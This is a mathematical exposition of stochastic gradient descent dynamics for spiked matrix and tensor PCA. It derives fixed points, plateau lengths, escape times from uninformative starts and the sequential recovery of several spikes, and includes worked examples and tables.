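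A heuristic calculation connects the two formulas. The shrinkage of x makes each sample's influence fade exponentially, by a factor of e every n/(4λc) steps at the stable fixed points. An average with exponentially fading weights suppresses noise as well as an equally weighted average over twice that many samples, which is M = n/(2λc). With this M, θ² = λ/c and the eigenvector formula becomes 1 − c/λ, the same as for SGD. For λ = 2, c = 1 and n = 10,000, the estimate is therefore only as accurate as the leading eigenvector computed from 2,500 samples, even if the run has used millions. This heuristic explains why a constant step size limits the final accuracy and why the limit improves as c falls.

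### Tensors: some warm starts fail

For k ≥ 3, the uninformative point m = 0, r² = c is stable at every fixed λ. Near it the signal's contribution is proportional to m^(k−1), while the shrinkage is −2kc^(k−1)m, which is larger when m is small. Any fixed point with nonzero overlap has r² = c and satisfies

λm^(k−2) = (m² + c)^(k−1).

To see when a positive solution exists, divide the right-hand side by m^(k−2) and minimise over m. The minimum is at m² = c(k−2)/k, and its value is the critical signal strength:

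λ_c = (c/k)^(k/2) (2k − 2)^(k−1) / (k − 2)^((k−2)/2).

At c = 1, λ_c is 3.08 for k = 3 and 6.75 for k = 4. Below λ_c, the overlap falls to zero from any starting point, however close to the spike. Above λ_c, the equation has two positive solutions; the smaller is unstable and the larger is stable. For even k, their negatives are also fixed points. Ben Arous and colleagues list both signs for every k ≥ 3, but for odd k a negative m cannot solve the equation because it makes the left-hand side negative.

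Take k = 3, c = 1 and λ = 4. The condition is 4m = (m² + 1)², with solutions m ≈ 0.296 and m = 1. If a run starts with r² = 1, then r² stays there and the overlap obeys

dm/dt = 6m(4m − (m² + 1)²).

At m = 0.2 the bracket is −0.28, and at m = 0.4 it is +0.25. With n = 10,000, a run with a warm start at m = 0.2 falls to 0.05 after about 4,200 samples, while one starting at 0.4 reaches 0.9 after about 3,000. Both starts contain information about the spike, but the run from 0.2 loses it.

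Gradient flow on the population loss has no such barrier. If its overlap is positive but small, x at first gets shorter. The pull of the signal falls in proportion to the (k−1)th power of the length, but the shrinkage falls faster, with the (2k−1)th power. Eventually the signal is the stronger of the two, and the overlap grows. In online SGD at the critical step size, noise prevents this by keeping the length near or above √c. For small c, the unstable point lies at about

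m = (c^(k−1)/λ)^(1/(k−2)),

which goes to zero with c. The table shows the change for k = 3 and λ = 4.

| c | Critical λ | Unstable m (the barrier) | Stable m | Final cosine with the spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 0.296 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.064 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 1.54 | 0.98 |

The stable m can exceed one because the length of x is not fixed, and the population loss is minimized at length λ^(1/k), which is 1.59 here. If c is above 1.19, the critical λ exceeds 4 and no starting point succeeds.

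For any fixed c, the barrier is at a positive overlap that does not depend on n. The overlap of a random start shrinks like 1/√n, so it falls below the barrier once n is large enough. A smaller c only increases the n at which this happens.

### Other models and other data

The balance at r² = c depends on shrinkage and noise growing with the same power of R, which is a special feature of the spiked model. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, applied the theorem to single-index models with squared loss. There the equation for r² also has one term that confines the length and another that "heats" it, but their balance depends on the function f. For f(s) = s² without label noise, heating grows faster than confinement at large lengths. If c exceeds about 0.09, heating is stronger at every length and r² diverges from a random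 start, so a step constant that is harmless in one model can be far too large in another.

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, examined how much the limits depend on Gaussian data. They study models whose loss depends on the data only through inner products with a fixed number of vectors, including single-index models and two-layer networks. As in the student networks of 1995, only the inner products between estimates have correctors. (In the printed formula the corrector has a minus sign, although noise can only lengthen an estimate.)

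They prove that the ordinary differential equation and the critical scale of the step size stay the same if independent non-Gaussian coordinates with the same mean and variance replace the Gaussian ones. The initial estimate and the hidden vectors must be spread over many coordinates, so that each inner product is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the estimate spread out for a number of steps proportional to n. The result can fail if the initial estimate is concentrated on a few coordinates.

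The agreement does not generally extend to the magnified scale. The error in the central limit theorem is of order 1/√n, so it vanishes from the unmagnified motion as n grows, but multiplying by √n makes it of order one. Gheissari and Jagannath give an example in which non-Gaussian data change the stochastic differential equation near the uninformative fixed point, and hence the motion during the plateau, without changing the ordinary differential equation.

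### Why the plateau looks infinite

In the limit, the overlap from a random start stays at zero for all t, so the plateau never ends. The same is true of the limit that Wang and colleagues found for online PCA, and Rangriz proves it for single-index models with an information exponent of at least two.

This is true even for a matrix above the threshold, where real runs escape. At λ = 2 and c = 1, with r² = 1, the overlap follows dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²). Starting from 0.01, a typical value for n = 10,000, it reaches 0.5 at about t = 1, after 10,000 samples. Each hundredfold increase in n delays this by only 0.58 units of time. The theorem concerns a fixed time as n goes to infinity, and n may have to be very large before the limit is accurate. For example, the overlap would still be below 0.1 at t = 3 only if n exceeded about 2.6 trillion.

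The error bounds have a similar limitation. For networks of fixed width, Veiga and colleagues bound the average distance between the run and its differential equation up to time τ by a constant times e^(Cτ)/√n, where C is another constant. This bound is useful only while τ is below about log n/(2C). Escape from an unstable fixed point also takes a time of order log n, because the same exponential growth ends the plateau and amplifies chance differences between runs.

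From a random start, the limiting path stays at m = 0 both below and above the matrix threshold. The two cases differ only in the stability of this fixed point, which determines whether a small overlap would grow. For tensors with fixed λ, a small overlap shrinks, and the equations do not cover signals that grow with n. The theorem can still describe the start of the escape from m = 0 if √n·m is used as the statistic.

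## From 2022: how long the dynamics stay near an uninformative start

At a random start, the rescaled overlap m̃ = √n·m is standard normal in every dimension n, so its limit as n grows is not zero. The 2022 theorem gives an equation for how m̃ evolves.

The step constant is c = 1 throughout this section, so the matrix threshold is λ = 1. A start with independent coordinates of variance 1/n then has r² = 1, the value at which noise and shrinkage balance, so the length of x does not affect the plateau.

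### A matrix near zero overlap

For k = 2, the overlap obeys dm/dt = 4m(λ − R²). While m is small, R² is close to 1, so m changes at a relative rate of about 4(λ − 1). Multiplying m by √n does not change this rate.

The noise has to be computed separately. If W is the noise matrix in one sample, the gradient noise in the direction of v is −2(vᵀWx + xᵀWv). For x of length one and nearly perpendicular to v, the two products are nearly independent and each has variance one, so the total variance is 8. A step of size 1/n turns this into a variance of 8/n² in m. The n steps in one unit of time add up to 8/n, and magnifying by √n gives 8. Hence

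dm̃ = 4(λ − 1)m̃ dt + 2√2 dB.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, meaning a random motion of constant strength combined with a force proportional to the distance from zero. The sign of λ − 1 decides which way the force points. For λ < 1 it pulls m̃ back, and the process settles into a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − λ). For λ > 1 it pushes m̃ away, and the variance at time t is

(λ/(λ − 1)) e^(8(λ−1)t) − 1/(λ − 1).

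At λ = 1 only the random motion is left, and the variance grows as 1 + 8t.

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both cases with n = 1,500 for 10n steps. At λ = 0.8 the overlap fluctuated around zero, and at λ = 1.2 it moved away from zero. For λ = 0.8, the equation gives a standard deviation of √5 for m̃, so m should typically be about 0.06, a little more than twice its size at a random start. Its correlation with its earlier value decays over about 1,900 steps, so the 15,000-step simulation is long enough to show several independent excursions.

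In this limit, noise acts on m̃ but not on the statistic r², so the system of two equations is degenerate. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that standard results on how long a diffusion takes to reach a given region require noise in every direction, so those results do not apply here directly.

### From the magnified equation to a visible overlap

Neither limiting equation covers a whole run. The magnified equation describes overlaps that are a fixed multiple of 1/√n, and the ballistic equation describes overlaps that do not shrink with n. For overlaps between these two scales, both equations reduce to growth at the rate 4(λ − 1) with negligible noise, so they can be joined.

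For λ > 1, factor the growth out of the first equation. After a short time,

m̃(t) ≈ e^(4(λ−1)t) √(λ/(λ − 1)) ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal number that stays fixed for the rest of the run. The overlap grows as if there had been no noise at all but a different start, with variance λ/(λ − 1) instead of 1. The extra 1/(λ − 1) comes from noise in the early steps, which the growth amplifies just as it amplifies the start. Later noise arrives when the overlap is already larger and matters less.

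The ballistic equation with r² = 1 is dm/dt = 4m(λ − 1 − m²), so m² follows a logistic curve that levels off at λ − 1. It reaches half that value when

8(λ − 1)t = log((λ − 1)/m₀²),

up to a term that vanishes for small m₀. Inserting the effective start m₀² = λξ²/((λ − 1)n) and multiplying by n steps per unit of time gives

steps ≈ n/(8(λ − 1)) × [log(n(λ − 1)²/λ) − log ξ²].

For n = 1,500 and ξ² = 1, this is about 3,700 steps at λ = 1.2 and 1,240 at λ = 2.

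Early noise shortens the typical plateau. Without this noise, the λ = 1.2 run would need about 5,300 steps from a start with m̃ = 1. At λ = 2, the noise shortens the run by only 130 steps, because the stronger signal leaves it less time to accumulate.

The noise also helps determine the effective start. The actual starting point accounts for a share (λ − 1)/λ of the effective start's variance, which is half at λ = 2 and a sixth at λ = 1.2. A run that begins closer to one end of the spike therefore often ends near the other. According to the equation, this happens in 25% of runs at λ = 2 and in 37% at λ = 1.2.

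### Support from the theory of unstable equilibria

The joining argument is heuristic for SGD, but mathematicians have made it rigorous for simpler systems. *Persistence of Small Noise and Random initial conditions* (Baker, Chigansky and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Kendall and Whittle on epidemics, which behave randomly while there are few cases and almost deterministically afterwards. The paper studies one-dimensional diffusions that start very close to an unstable fixed point. On any fixed time interval the limit is zero, as it is for SGD. If time is instead measured from a point that grows like the logarithm of the inverse noise level, the path converges to a solution of the noise-free equation with a random starting value. The proof follows the same two stages, first a linear equation with noise and then the full equation without it.

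Their result does not apply directly to the spiked model, because the noise in their models vanishes at the fixed point. For example, a mutant gene that dies out stays extinct, so some runs never escape. In the spiked model, the noise is as strong at m = 0 as it is nearby, so no run can get stuck there.

Bakhtin's *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* treats noise that does not vanish. Let a be the growth rate at the equilibrium and ε the noise strength. Bakhtin proves that the exit time minus log(1/ε)/a converges to a constant minus log(s|N|)/a, where N is standard normal. For a start exactly at the equilibrium, s² = 1/(2a). Substituting a = 4(λ − 1) and ε² = 8/n gives a start with effective variance 1/((λ − 1)n). The random start adds 1/n to this variance, and the sum is the value used above.

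The kind of noise seems to matter little. *Exit time asymptotics for dynamical systems with fast random switching* (2019) proves a limit of the same form, a logarithm plus a random correction, for a one-dimensional system whose randomness comes from rapid switching between forces. This is encouraging for SGD, whose noise comes in discrete steps. But all three results keep the dimension fixed, whereas in SGD the dimension and the noise level change together. A proof for SGD also has to control r² throughout the escape.

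### How much the escape time varies

As in the drift-only calculation, all runs share the term of order n log n. They differ only in the term −[n/(8(λ − 1))] log ξ², which is of order n. The table gives the number of steps to reach half the final m² for the fastest 5% of runs, the median run and the slowest 5%.

| n | λ | Fastest 5%, at most | Median | Slowest 5%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
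| 1,500 | 1.2 | 2,400 | 4,400 | 8,900 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 990 | 1,390 | 2,280 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 5.7 million | 7.0 million | 10.0 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |

Very slow runs are again rare. At λ = 1.2 and n = 1,500, only about one run in 500 would fail to reach the halfway point within the simulation's 15,000 steps.

This spread makes an average over runs hard to interpret. Take λ = 2 and look at every run after exactly (n log n)/8 steps. The joined equations give

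m² = 2ξ²/(1 + 2ξ²)

at that moment, however large n is. In the middle 90% of runs m² ranges from 0.01 to 0.88, with a median of 0.48. Some runs are still on the plateau while others have almost finished, and the averaged curve rises more gradually than any single one. Aligning the runs at the moment when each reaches, say, half its final m² would recover the common shape.

The plateau is also not much longer than the rise unless n is very large. The climb from 10% to 90% of the final m² takes 4.4n/(8(λ − 1)) steps. At n = 1,500 and λ = 1.2 that is about 4,100 steps, more than the 3,700 it takes a run with ξ² = 1 to get halfway. Even at n = 1,000,000 and λ = 2, the climb takes a third as long as getting halfway. A long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise appears only in the limit of large n, and for matrices the plateau's length relative to the rise grows only logarithmically with n.

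### Slowing down near λ = 1

As λ approaches 1 from above, the growth rate goes to zero and the plateau lengthens roughly like 1/(λ − 1). At n = 1,000,000, lowering λ from 2 to 1.1 raises the time for ξ² = 1 from 1.6 to 11.4 million steps. (Gradient flow on one fixed matrix slows down like 1/(λ − 1)², on that problem's own scale for λ, because there the noise is the same at every step.)

The formula fails when λ is within about 1/√n of 1, because n(λ − 1)² is then no longer large. At n = 2,000 and λ = 1.02, the logarithm is already negative. The formula fails here because the final overlap √(λ − 1) is no larger than noise alone can produce, so there is no separate stage of noise-free growth.

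Inside this window a different balance holds. At λ = 1 exactly, the overlap follows

dm = −4m³ dt + √(8/n) dB.

The random motion spreads m out until the cubic term limits it to a size of order n^(−1/4), which takes on the order of n^(3/2) steps. The stationary density is proportional to exp(−nm⁴/4), which for n = 2,000 gives a typical overlap of 0.12, compared with 0.02 at a random start.

Ben Arous and colleagues also ran simulations close to λ = 1, with n = 2,000 and again 10n steps. At that size, λ would have to differ from 1 by clearly more than 0.02 before one could tell from a run which side of the threshold it is on. An overlap of 0.12 reached by diffusion is close to the final overlap of 0.14 that the ballistic equation predicts for λ = 1.02. The sign of the overlap is a better test, because it keeps changing in the window, whereas well above the threshold a run keeps the sign it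 escaped with.

### How much of the n log n time is proved

Ben Arous and colleagues wrote that one could "in principle" show that SGD reaches the informative fixed points in order n log n steps for every λ > 1. They suggested applying the magnified limit at a sequence of scales between 1/√n and 1. They did not do this, so the formula above combines two proved limits with an unproved step between them.

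Their 2020 theorem on the information exponent shows that a close variant of this algorithm, which keeps x on the sphere and uses smaller steps, needs more than order n log n samples and succeeds with more than order n(log n)². *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) gives an upper bound without the extra logarithm for a different problem, a single-index model with structure at several scales. With step size δ, both overlaps that the proof tracks reach a fixed level within a constant times (log n)/δ steps, which would be order n log n steps for δ of order 1/n. The bound holds with a probability tied to a favourable start, and it does not give the distribution of the time.

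Gheissari and Jagannath prove that SGD on non-Gaussian data behaves as if the data were Gaussian for up to εn log n steps, for some small ε. This covers a fixed fraction of the plateau but possibly not all of it. The ballistic equation, and therefore the growth rate near m = 0, is the same for both kinds of data, which suggests that the leading n log n term is also the same. The random shift may differ, because it depends on the magnified equation, which they show can change with the data.

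### Matrices below the threshold

When λ < 1, more samples do not really help the estimate correlate with the spike at this step size, although Ben Arous and colleagues say that the pull towards zero suggests many more are needed. This is because the ballistic equation has no fixed point with a nonzero overlap when λ < 1. Even from a warm start, the overlap shrinks by a factor of at least e every n/(4(1 − λ)) steps once r² = 1.

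Large overlaps can still occur by chance. At λ = 0.8 and n = 1,500, an overlap of 0.5 is nearly nine standard deviations from zero, so the wait for one would be extremely long, and the estimate would then drift back within a few thousand steps. The escape time, if defined as a first-passage time, is therefore finite here but not useful.

### Tensors with a fixed signal

For k ≥ 3 and fixed λ, the signal disappears from the magnified equation. It contributes 2kλm^(k−1) to the growth of m, which becomes 2kλn^(−(k−2)/2)m̃^(k−1) after magnification and tends to zero. What is left is

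dm̃ = −2k m̃ dt + 2√k dB.

The stationary variance of this process is one, the same as at a random start, so the distribution of m̃ does not change during the plateau. The correlation with its earlier position decays over about n/(2k) steps, after which the run is in effect at a new random start.

Rangriz proves the corresponding result for single-index models. If the information exponent is at least three and r² begins at a fixed point, m̃ is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process whose drift always points toward zero. This is because gradient noise always lengthens x, so the length of x can stay constant only if another force shrinks it, and near m = 0 that force also shrinks the overlap. With an exponent of three or more, the signal is too weak near zero to add a linear term that could oppose this force. If the exponent is two, the signal does add a linear term, and the drift can point toward or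 away from zero.

When λ is above the critical value λ_c from the ballistic equation (3.08 for k = 3), an informative fixed point exists, but a random start has to cross the barrier to reach it. For k = 3 and λ = 4, the barrier is at overlap m = 0.296. At n = 10,000 this is about 30 standard deviations from zero. The drift points back towards zero everywhere before the barrier, so the overlap can cross only through a rare run of noise in one direction.

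Large-deviation theory gives an estimate of the waiting time for such events. In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues prove that SGD with a small constant step η in a fixed dimension takes roughly e^(E/η) steps on average to reach the global minimum, where E measures the obstacles on the way. In the simplest case, where the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction, the obstacle to moving from one critical point to a higher one is 2/σ² times the difference in loss, and there is no obstacle to moving down.

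The worked example is a function of two variables with three minima, where the run starts near the middle one. The deepest trap determines the mean time to reach the global minimum, even though it does not lie between the start and that minimum, because some runs fall into it first. With 500 runs at each step size η, the mean time grew exponentially in 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The histogram of times had two peaks, one for runs that went directly to the global minimum and one for runs that visited the trap first. This is another way a single problem can have two convergence times.

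To extend the idea to tensors, one has to apply the theory to the equations for m and r², whose noise has variance of order 1/n, because the barrier comes from the corrector rather than the population loss. This step is heuristic because limit theorems for typical paths do not control exponentially rare ones.

For a large fixed λ the barrier lies at a small overlap, where r² = 1 is a good approximation and the noise is nearly constant. Dividing the drift of m by half the noise variance and integrating from zero gives the height

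n(m²/2 − λm^k/k).

Its maximum is at m = λ^(−1/(k−2)), where it equals

((k − 2)/(2k)) · n · λ^(−2/(k−2)).

The mean waiting time grows like the exponential of this number. For k = 3 and λ = 4 the height is n/96, and using the full drift and noise of m, with r² still held at 1, raises it to about 0.012n. At n = 1,000 the wait would be on the order of 100,000 units of time, or 100 million steps, and at n = 10,000 the exponent is about 120. Letting the length of x change as well might lower the height somewhat, but the waiting time would remain exponential in n.

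This results from the step size as well as the tensor problem. The 2020 theorem uses steps that shrink faster than 1/n and requires only about n^(k−1) samples at the same signal strength.

### Tensors with a signal that grows with n

The barrier height also shows how strong the signal has to be for steps of size 1/n. Setting

λ = Λn^((k−2)/2)

cancels the factor n and leaves a height of ((k − 2)/(2k)) Λ^(−2/(k−2)), which is finite. With order n samples, this choice of λ gives S of order n^((k−1)/2), the usual level for plain gradient methods.

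The published paper by Ben Arous and colleagues gives a different picture at this level. It prints a drift that equals 2k(Λ − 1)m̃ when r² = 1. Like the matrix equation, this would change sharply from stable to unstable at Λ = 1. The linear form cannot be right for k ≥ 3. Magnifying the signal term gives

√n · 2kλm^(k−1) = 2kΛ m̃^(k−1),

since the powers of n cancel exactly, and the correct equation is

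dm̃ = 2k(Λm̃^(k−1) − m̃) dt + 2√k dB.

With the power k − 1, zero is a stable point of the drift for every Λ, and there is no transition at Λ = 1. The force points outward beyond m̃ = Λ^(−1/(k−2)), and the barrier gets lower as Λ increases. At Λ = 1 its height is 1/6 for k = 3 and 1/4 for k = 4. Escape is already easy at these heights, because a barrier well below one hardly slows the noise.

For k = 3, the mean escape time of this equation is given exactly by an integral. The table shows its value for the least favourable start, far on the negative side. Escape from a start near zero is slightly faster on average.

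| Λ | λ at n = 10,000 | Barrier height | Mean escape time (units of n steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 17 | 18 million |

The time rises smoothly as Λ falls through 1 and becomes prohibitive only well below 1. A simulation with a fixed number of steps would show something like a threshold, but its position would depend on the number of steps. With polynomially many steps, the barrier can be as high as a multiple of log n, so λ can be smaller than n^((k−2)/2) by a power of log n. Wu and Zhou proved a similar gain for power iteration, where repeated random overlaps also give the run many attempts.

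The noise changes two conclusions of the drift-only calculation for tensors. In that calculation, half of all random starts stall when k is odd, but the noise moves m̃ across zero within a fraction of a unit of time. The power-law tail of very slow runs also disappears. The influence of the starting overlap fades after n/(2k) steps, so an unusually small overlap causes little delay, and the probability of a long delay falls exponentially with its length.

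The equation covers only the beginning of the escape. In the limit, m̃ diverges in finite time, so the overlap grows beyond the scale 1/√n. Once the overlap is of order one, the gradient is of order λ, which grows with n, and the conditions of the theorem no longer hold. For k = 4, a single step of size 1/n would then move x by order one, so the step size would have to shrink for the run to finish.

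### Timescales by order, signal and start

These are the times for fresh samples and steps of size 1/n, where λ_c is the critical strength from the ballistic equation.

| Signal | Start | Number of steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, λ > 1 | Warm | Order n to approach the informative fixed point | Limit theorem |
| k = 2, λ > 1 | Random | (n log n)/(8(λ − 1)) plus a random shift of order n | Two limit theorems, joined heuristically |
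| k = 2, λ within about 1/√n of 1 | Random | Order n^(3/2) to reach an overlap of order n^(−1/4) | Heuristic |
| k = 2, λ < 1 | Warm or random | No lasting recovery; a warm start fades over order n/(1 − λ) | Limit theorem for the fading |
| k ≥ 3, fixed λ < λ_c | Warm or random | No lasting recovery; a warm start fades over order n | Limit theorem for the fading |
| k ≥ 3, fixed λ > λ_c | Warm, beyond the barrier | Order n to approach the informative fixed point | Limit theorem |
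| k ≥ 3, fixed λ > λ_c | Random, or warm but short of the barrier | Exponential in n | Heuristic, from large deviations |
| k ≥ 3, λ = Λn^((k−2)/2) | Random | Order n to leave the scale 1/√n, with a factor that grows exponentially in the barrier height | Corrected limiting equation |

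## 2024 to 2026: several spikes and one plateau for each

With a single spike, a run has only one plateau. If the data contain several spikes, the run usually recovers them one after another, with a possible new plateau before each. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) worked out this process for gradient flow in *Permutation Recovery of Spikes in Noisy High-Dimensional Tensor Estimation*, and their companion papers cover online SGD and Langevin dynamics.

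### The model with several spikes

One sample is now

Y = √n (λ₁ v₁⊗…⊗v₁ + … + λ_r v_r⊗…⊗v_r) + W.

The spikes v₁, …, v_r are perpendicular unit vectors with strengths λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_r, and neither r nor the strengths change with n. Because of the extra √n, we must multiply the sample counts below by n to compare them with the unit scale.

The algorithm keeps r estimates x₁, …, x_r, also perpendicular and of length one, and restores these properties after every step. Its loss is minus the sum of λ_j√n⟨Y, x_j⊗…⊗x_j⟩, which amounts to maximum likelihood with known strengths. There are r² overlaps, m_ij = ⟨v_i, x_j⟩, one for every pair of a spike and an estimate. At a random start each is about z_ij/√n, where the z_ij are nearly independent standard normal numbers. Up to a constant factor, the population loss is

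Φ = −Σ λ_iλ_j m_ij^k,

summed over all pairs.

The weights λ_j pair each estimate with a particular spike, since the loss is lowest when x₁ matches v₁, x₂ matches v₂ and so on. Ben Arous and colleagues call this outcome exact recovery. For two spikes with strengths 3 and 1, exact recovery gives a loss of −(9 + 1) = −10. If x₁ matches v₂ and x₂ matches v₁, both spikes are still recovered, but only up to a permutation, and the loss is higher, at −(3 + 3) = −6.

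Whether a run can get stuck in the swapped arrangement depends on k. Rotating both estimates by a small angle θ within the plane of the two spikes reduces the swapped overlaps to cos θ and makes the other two ±sin θ. For k = 2, the loss becomes −6cos²θ − 10sin²θ = −6 − 4sin²θ, which falls as soon as θ leaves zero, so the run eventually moves on to exact recovery. For k ≥ 3, the sine terms lower the loss by at most order θ^k, while the shrinking cosines raise it by order θ². The swapped arrangement is therefore a local minimum, and a run that reaches it stays there.

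### The escape time of each overlap

Without noise, gradient flow moves the overlaps according to

dm_ij/dt = kλ_iλ_j m_ij^(k−1) − (k/2) Σ λ_a m_aj m_ab m_ib (λ_j m_aj^(k−2) + λ_b m_ab^(k−2)),

where the sum runs over all a and b from 1 to r. The sum comes from keeping the estimates perpendicular and of length one. Every term in it contains at least two more factors of m than the drift, so near a random start it is negligible and each overlap grows independently:

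dm_ij/dt ≈ kλ_iλ_j m_ij^(k−1).

This is the single-spike equation with λ_iλ_j in the rate. For k ≥ 3, integrating it from z_ij/√n gives an escape time of about

T_ij ≈ n^((k−2)/2) / (k(k−2) λ_iλ_j z_ij^(k−2)),

and for k = 2 the time to reach a fixed overlap ε is

T_ij ≈ log(ε√n/z_ij) / (2λ_iλ_j).

For online SGD with steps of size δ/n, one unit of this time takes √n/δ samples. (The printed outline for online SGD leaves out a factor of √n and a factor of k − 2 from the tensor formula. The papers on gradient flow and Langevin dynamics have the factor k − 2, and their units of time do not need the √n.)

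The table shows these formulas for strengths 3 and 1, n = 10,000 and four initial overlaps of 0.01.

| Overlap | λ_iλ_j | Time to reach 0.5 if alone, k = 2 | Time to reach 0.5 if alone, k = 3 | Size when m₁₁ reaches 0.5, k = 2 | Size when m₁₁ reaches 0.5, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁₁ | 9 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| m₁₂ and m₂₁ | 3 | 0.65 | 10.9 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| m₂₂ | 1 | 1.96 | 32.7 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

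If the overlaps grew independently, m₁₂ and m₂₁ would be next to escape, but they cannot both be large while m₁₁ is close to one, because x₁ would have to point towards both v₁ and v₂.

### Sequential elimination

The sum in the equation prevents this, and it takes effect well before m₁₁ is close to one. Once m₁₁ is much larger than the other overlaps, only one term in the equation for m₁₂ still matters, and

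dm₁₂/dt ≈ kλ₁λ₂ m₁₂^(k−1) − (k/2) λ₁² m₁₁^k m₁₂.

The equation for m₂₁ has the same form, with a second term twice as large. For k ≥ 3, m₁₂ and m₂₁ begin to shrink when m₁₁ reaches the order of n^(−(k−2)/(2k)). This level tends to zero as n grows, so for very large n they begin to shrink before any overlap is visible, but the decrease is slow. For k = 3 the level is of order n^(−1/6), and in the example m₂₁ begins to shrink when m₁₁ is about 0.17, and m₁₂ when m₁₁ is about 0.21. Once m₁₁ is close to one, m₁₂ falls by a factor of e every 0.07 units of time.

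The overlap m₂₂ belongs to a different spike and a different estimate. The main disturbance to it is proportional to the product m₁₂m₂₁, which is only of order 1/n. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this disturbance lowers m₂₂ by at most about (log n)/n. In the example, that is 0.0009, while m₂₂ is 0.01. Once m₁₂ and m₂₁ have shrunk, m₂₂ continues to grow as if its spike were the only one.

With more than two spikes, the same elimination repeats, and the fastest of the remaining overlaps escapes next. For k ≥ 3, Ben Arous and colleagues describe the order using an r × r table of the initial values of λ_iλ_j m_ij^(k−2). They pick the largest entry, delete its row and column, and repeat.

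### Tensors: chance can override strength

For k ≥ 3 the initial overlap appears in this ranking as a factor, so a lucky pair can beat a stronger one. In the example with strengths 3 and 1 and k = 3, the pair (v₁, x₁) wins if 9z₁₁ is larger than 3z₁₂, 3z₂₁ and z₂₂. Treating the z_ij as independent and conditioning on all four being positive, this happens in about 71% of starts. In about 28%, m₁₂ or m₂₁ wins, and the run ends in the swapped arrangement with a loss of −6. (In the remaining 1%, m₂₂ escapes first and the final result is still exact recovery.)

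Increasing the gap in strength reduces the chance of a swap only slowly. When λ₁/λ₂ is large, that chance is about 0.9λ₂/λ₁ for k = 3, so keeping it to 10% requires a ratio of 9. For k = 4, the same limit requires a ratio of 81, because the initial overlaps enter as squares.

Spikes also compete in this way under power iteration. *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (2020) follows a single estimate on data with several spikes. For matrices, the estimate always converges to the strongest spike. For k ≥ 3, it converges to the spike with the largest product of strength and initial overlap to the power k − 2, so it can converge to any spike, but is more likely to reach a stronger one. With k = 3 and two spikes of strengths 3 and 1, it converges to the weaker one in about 20% of random starts. Power iteration has no weights and no other estimates, so the competition does not depend on those features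 of the maximum likelihood loss.

For odd k, some spikes may never be recovered. Negative overlaps stall, as they do with a single spike, so the procedure skips the negative entries in the table and can run out of positive ones before every spike has a partner. With two equally strong spikes and k = 3, a random start has a 35% chance of recovering both, based on a count of the possible sign patterns. In one of 16 starts, all four overlaps are negative and neither spike is recovered. For even k, every spike gets a partner, up to sign.

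### Matrices: strength decides

For k = 2, the time an overlap takes to grow depends only logarithmically on its initial value, while the strengths multiply its growth rate. With strengths 3 and 1, m₁₁ grows at rate 18, m₁₂ and m₂₁ at rate 6, and m₂₂ at rate 2. For large n, typical differences between initial overlaps cannot offset these differences in growth rate. Any fixed ratio above one between successive strengths gives exact recovery with probability tending to one.

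The competition is closer than for tensors, however. By the time m₁₁ escapes, m₁₂ and m₂₁ have grown to about n^(−(1−ρ)/2) and m₂₂ to n^(−(1−ρ²)/2), where ρ = λ₂/λ₁, all above the starting level of n^(−1/2). Elimination also begins later. In the equation for m₂₁, the growth rate is 2λ₁λ₂ and the shrinkage rate is 2λ₁²m₁₁², so m₂₁ starts to shrink only once m₁₁ exceeds √ρ, which is 0.58 in the example. Ben Arous and colleagues give this value for m₁₂ as well in their paper on Langevin dynamics, but by the same equation its turning point is slightly higher, at √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)), or 0.71.

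The second spike survives because m₂₂ is larger than the product m₁₂m₂₁ that disturbs it, but only by a factor of n^((1−ρ)²/2), up to constants. At n = 10,000, this factor is about 8 for ρ = 1/3 and 1.05 for ρ = 0.9. The proofs therefore require log n to exceed a bound that depends on the gap between the strengths, so results for close strengths may have little bearing on problems of realistic size.

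### Separate drops in the loss

When overlap m_ij escapes, the population loss falls by λ_iλ_j. In the example with k = 3 and exact recovery, it falls by 9 after about 3.6 units of time and by another 1 after about 33. The plateau between the two drops is about eight times as long as the first plateau. It begins after 90% of the total decrease, so someone watching the curve could easily mistake it for convergence.

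The heights of the drops also show which arrangement the run has reached. A swapped run has two drops of 3, at times that depend on z₁₂ and z₂₁. When the spikes are equally strong, all drops have the same height, and only the overlaps show which estimate found which spike.

The steps look more distinct for k = 3 than for k = 2. In the example with k = 3, the second drop comes after a plateau of 29 units and takes about 0.9 units, measured from 10% to 90% of its height. With k = 2, the drop takes 1.1 units and the two escapes are only 1.7 units apart, so the curve has a bend instead of a long flat stretch. The time between escapes grows like log n for k = 2 and like n^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3.

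For k ≥ 3, each spike's escape time is multiplied by a separate random factor, so the second spike can appear very late even if the first appeared at a typical time. Averaging the loss over many runs would therefore smooth out the later steps in particular.

Many spikes can also produce a smooth curve in a single run. Suppose the strengths fall off as λ_j = j^(−a) with a > 1/2, and ignore differences in the starts. The jth spike then escapes at a time proportional to j^(2a) and lowers the loss by j^(−2a). At time t the run has found about t^(1/(2a)) spikes, and adding up the drops still to come gives a remaining loss proportional to

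t^(−(2a−1)/(2a)).

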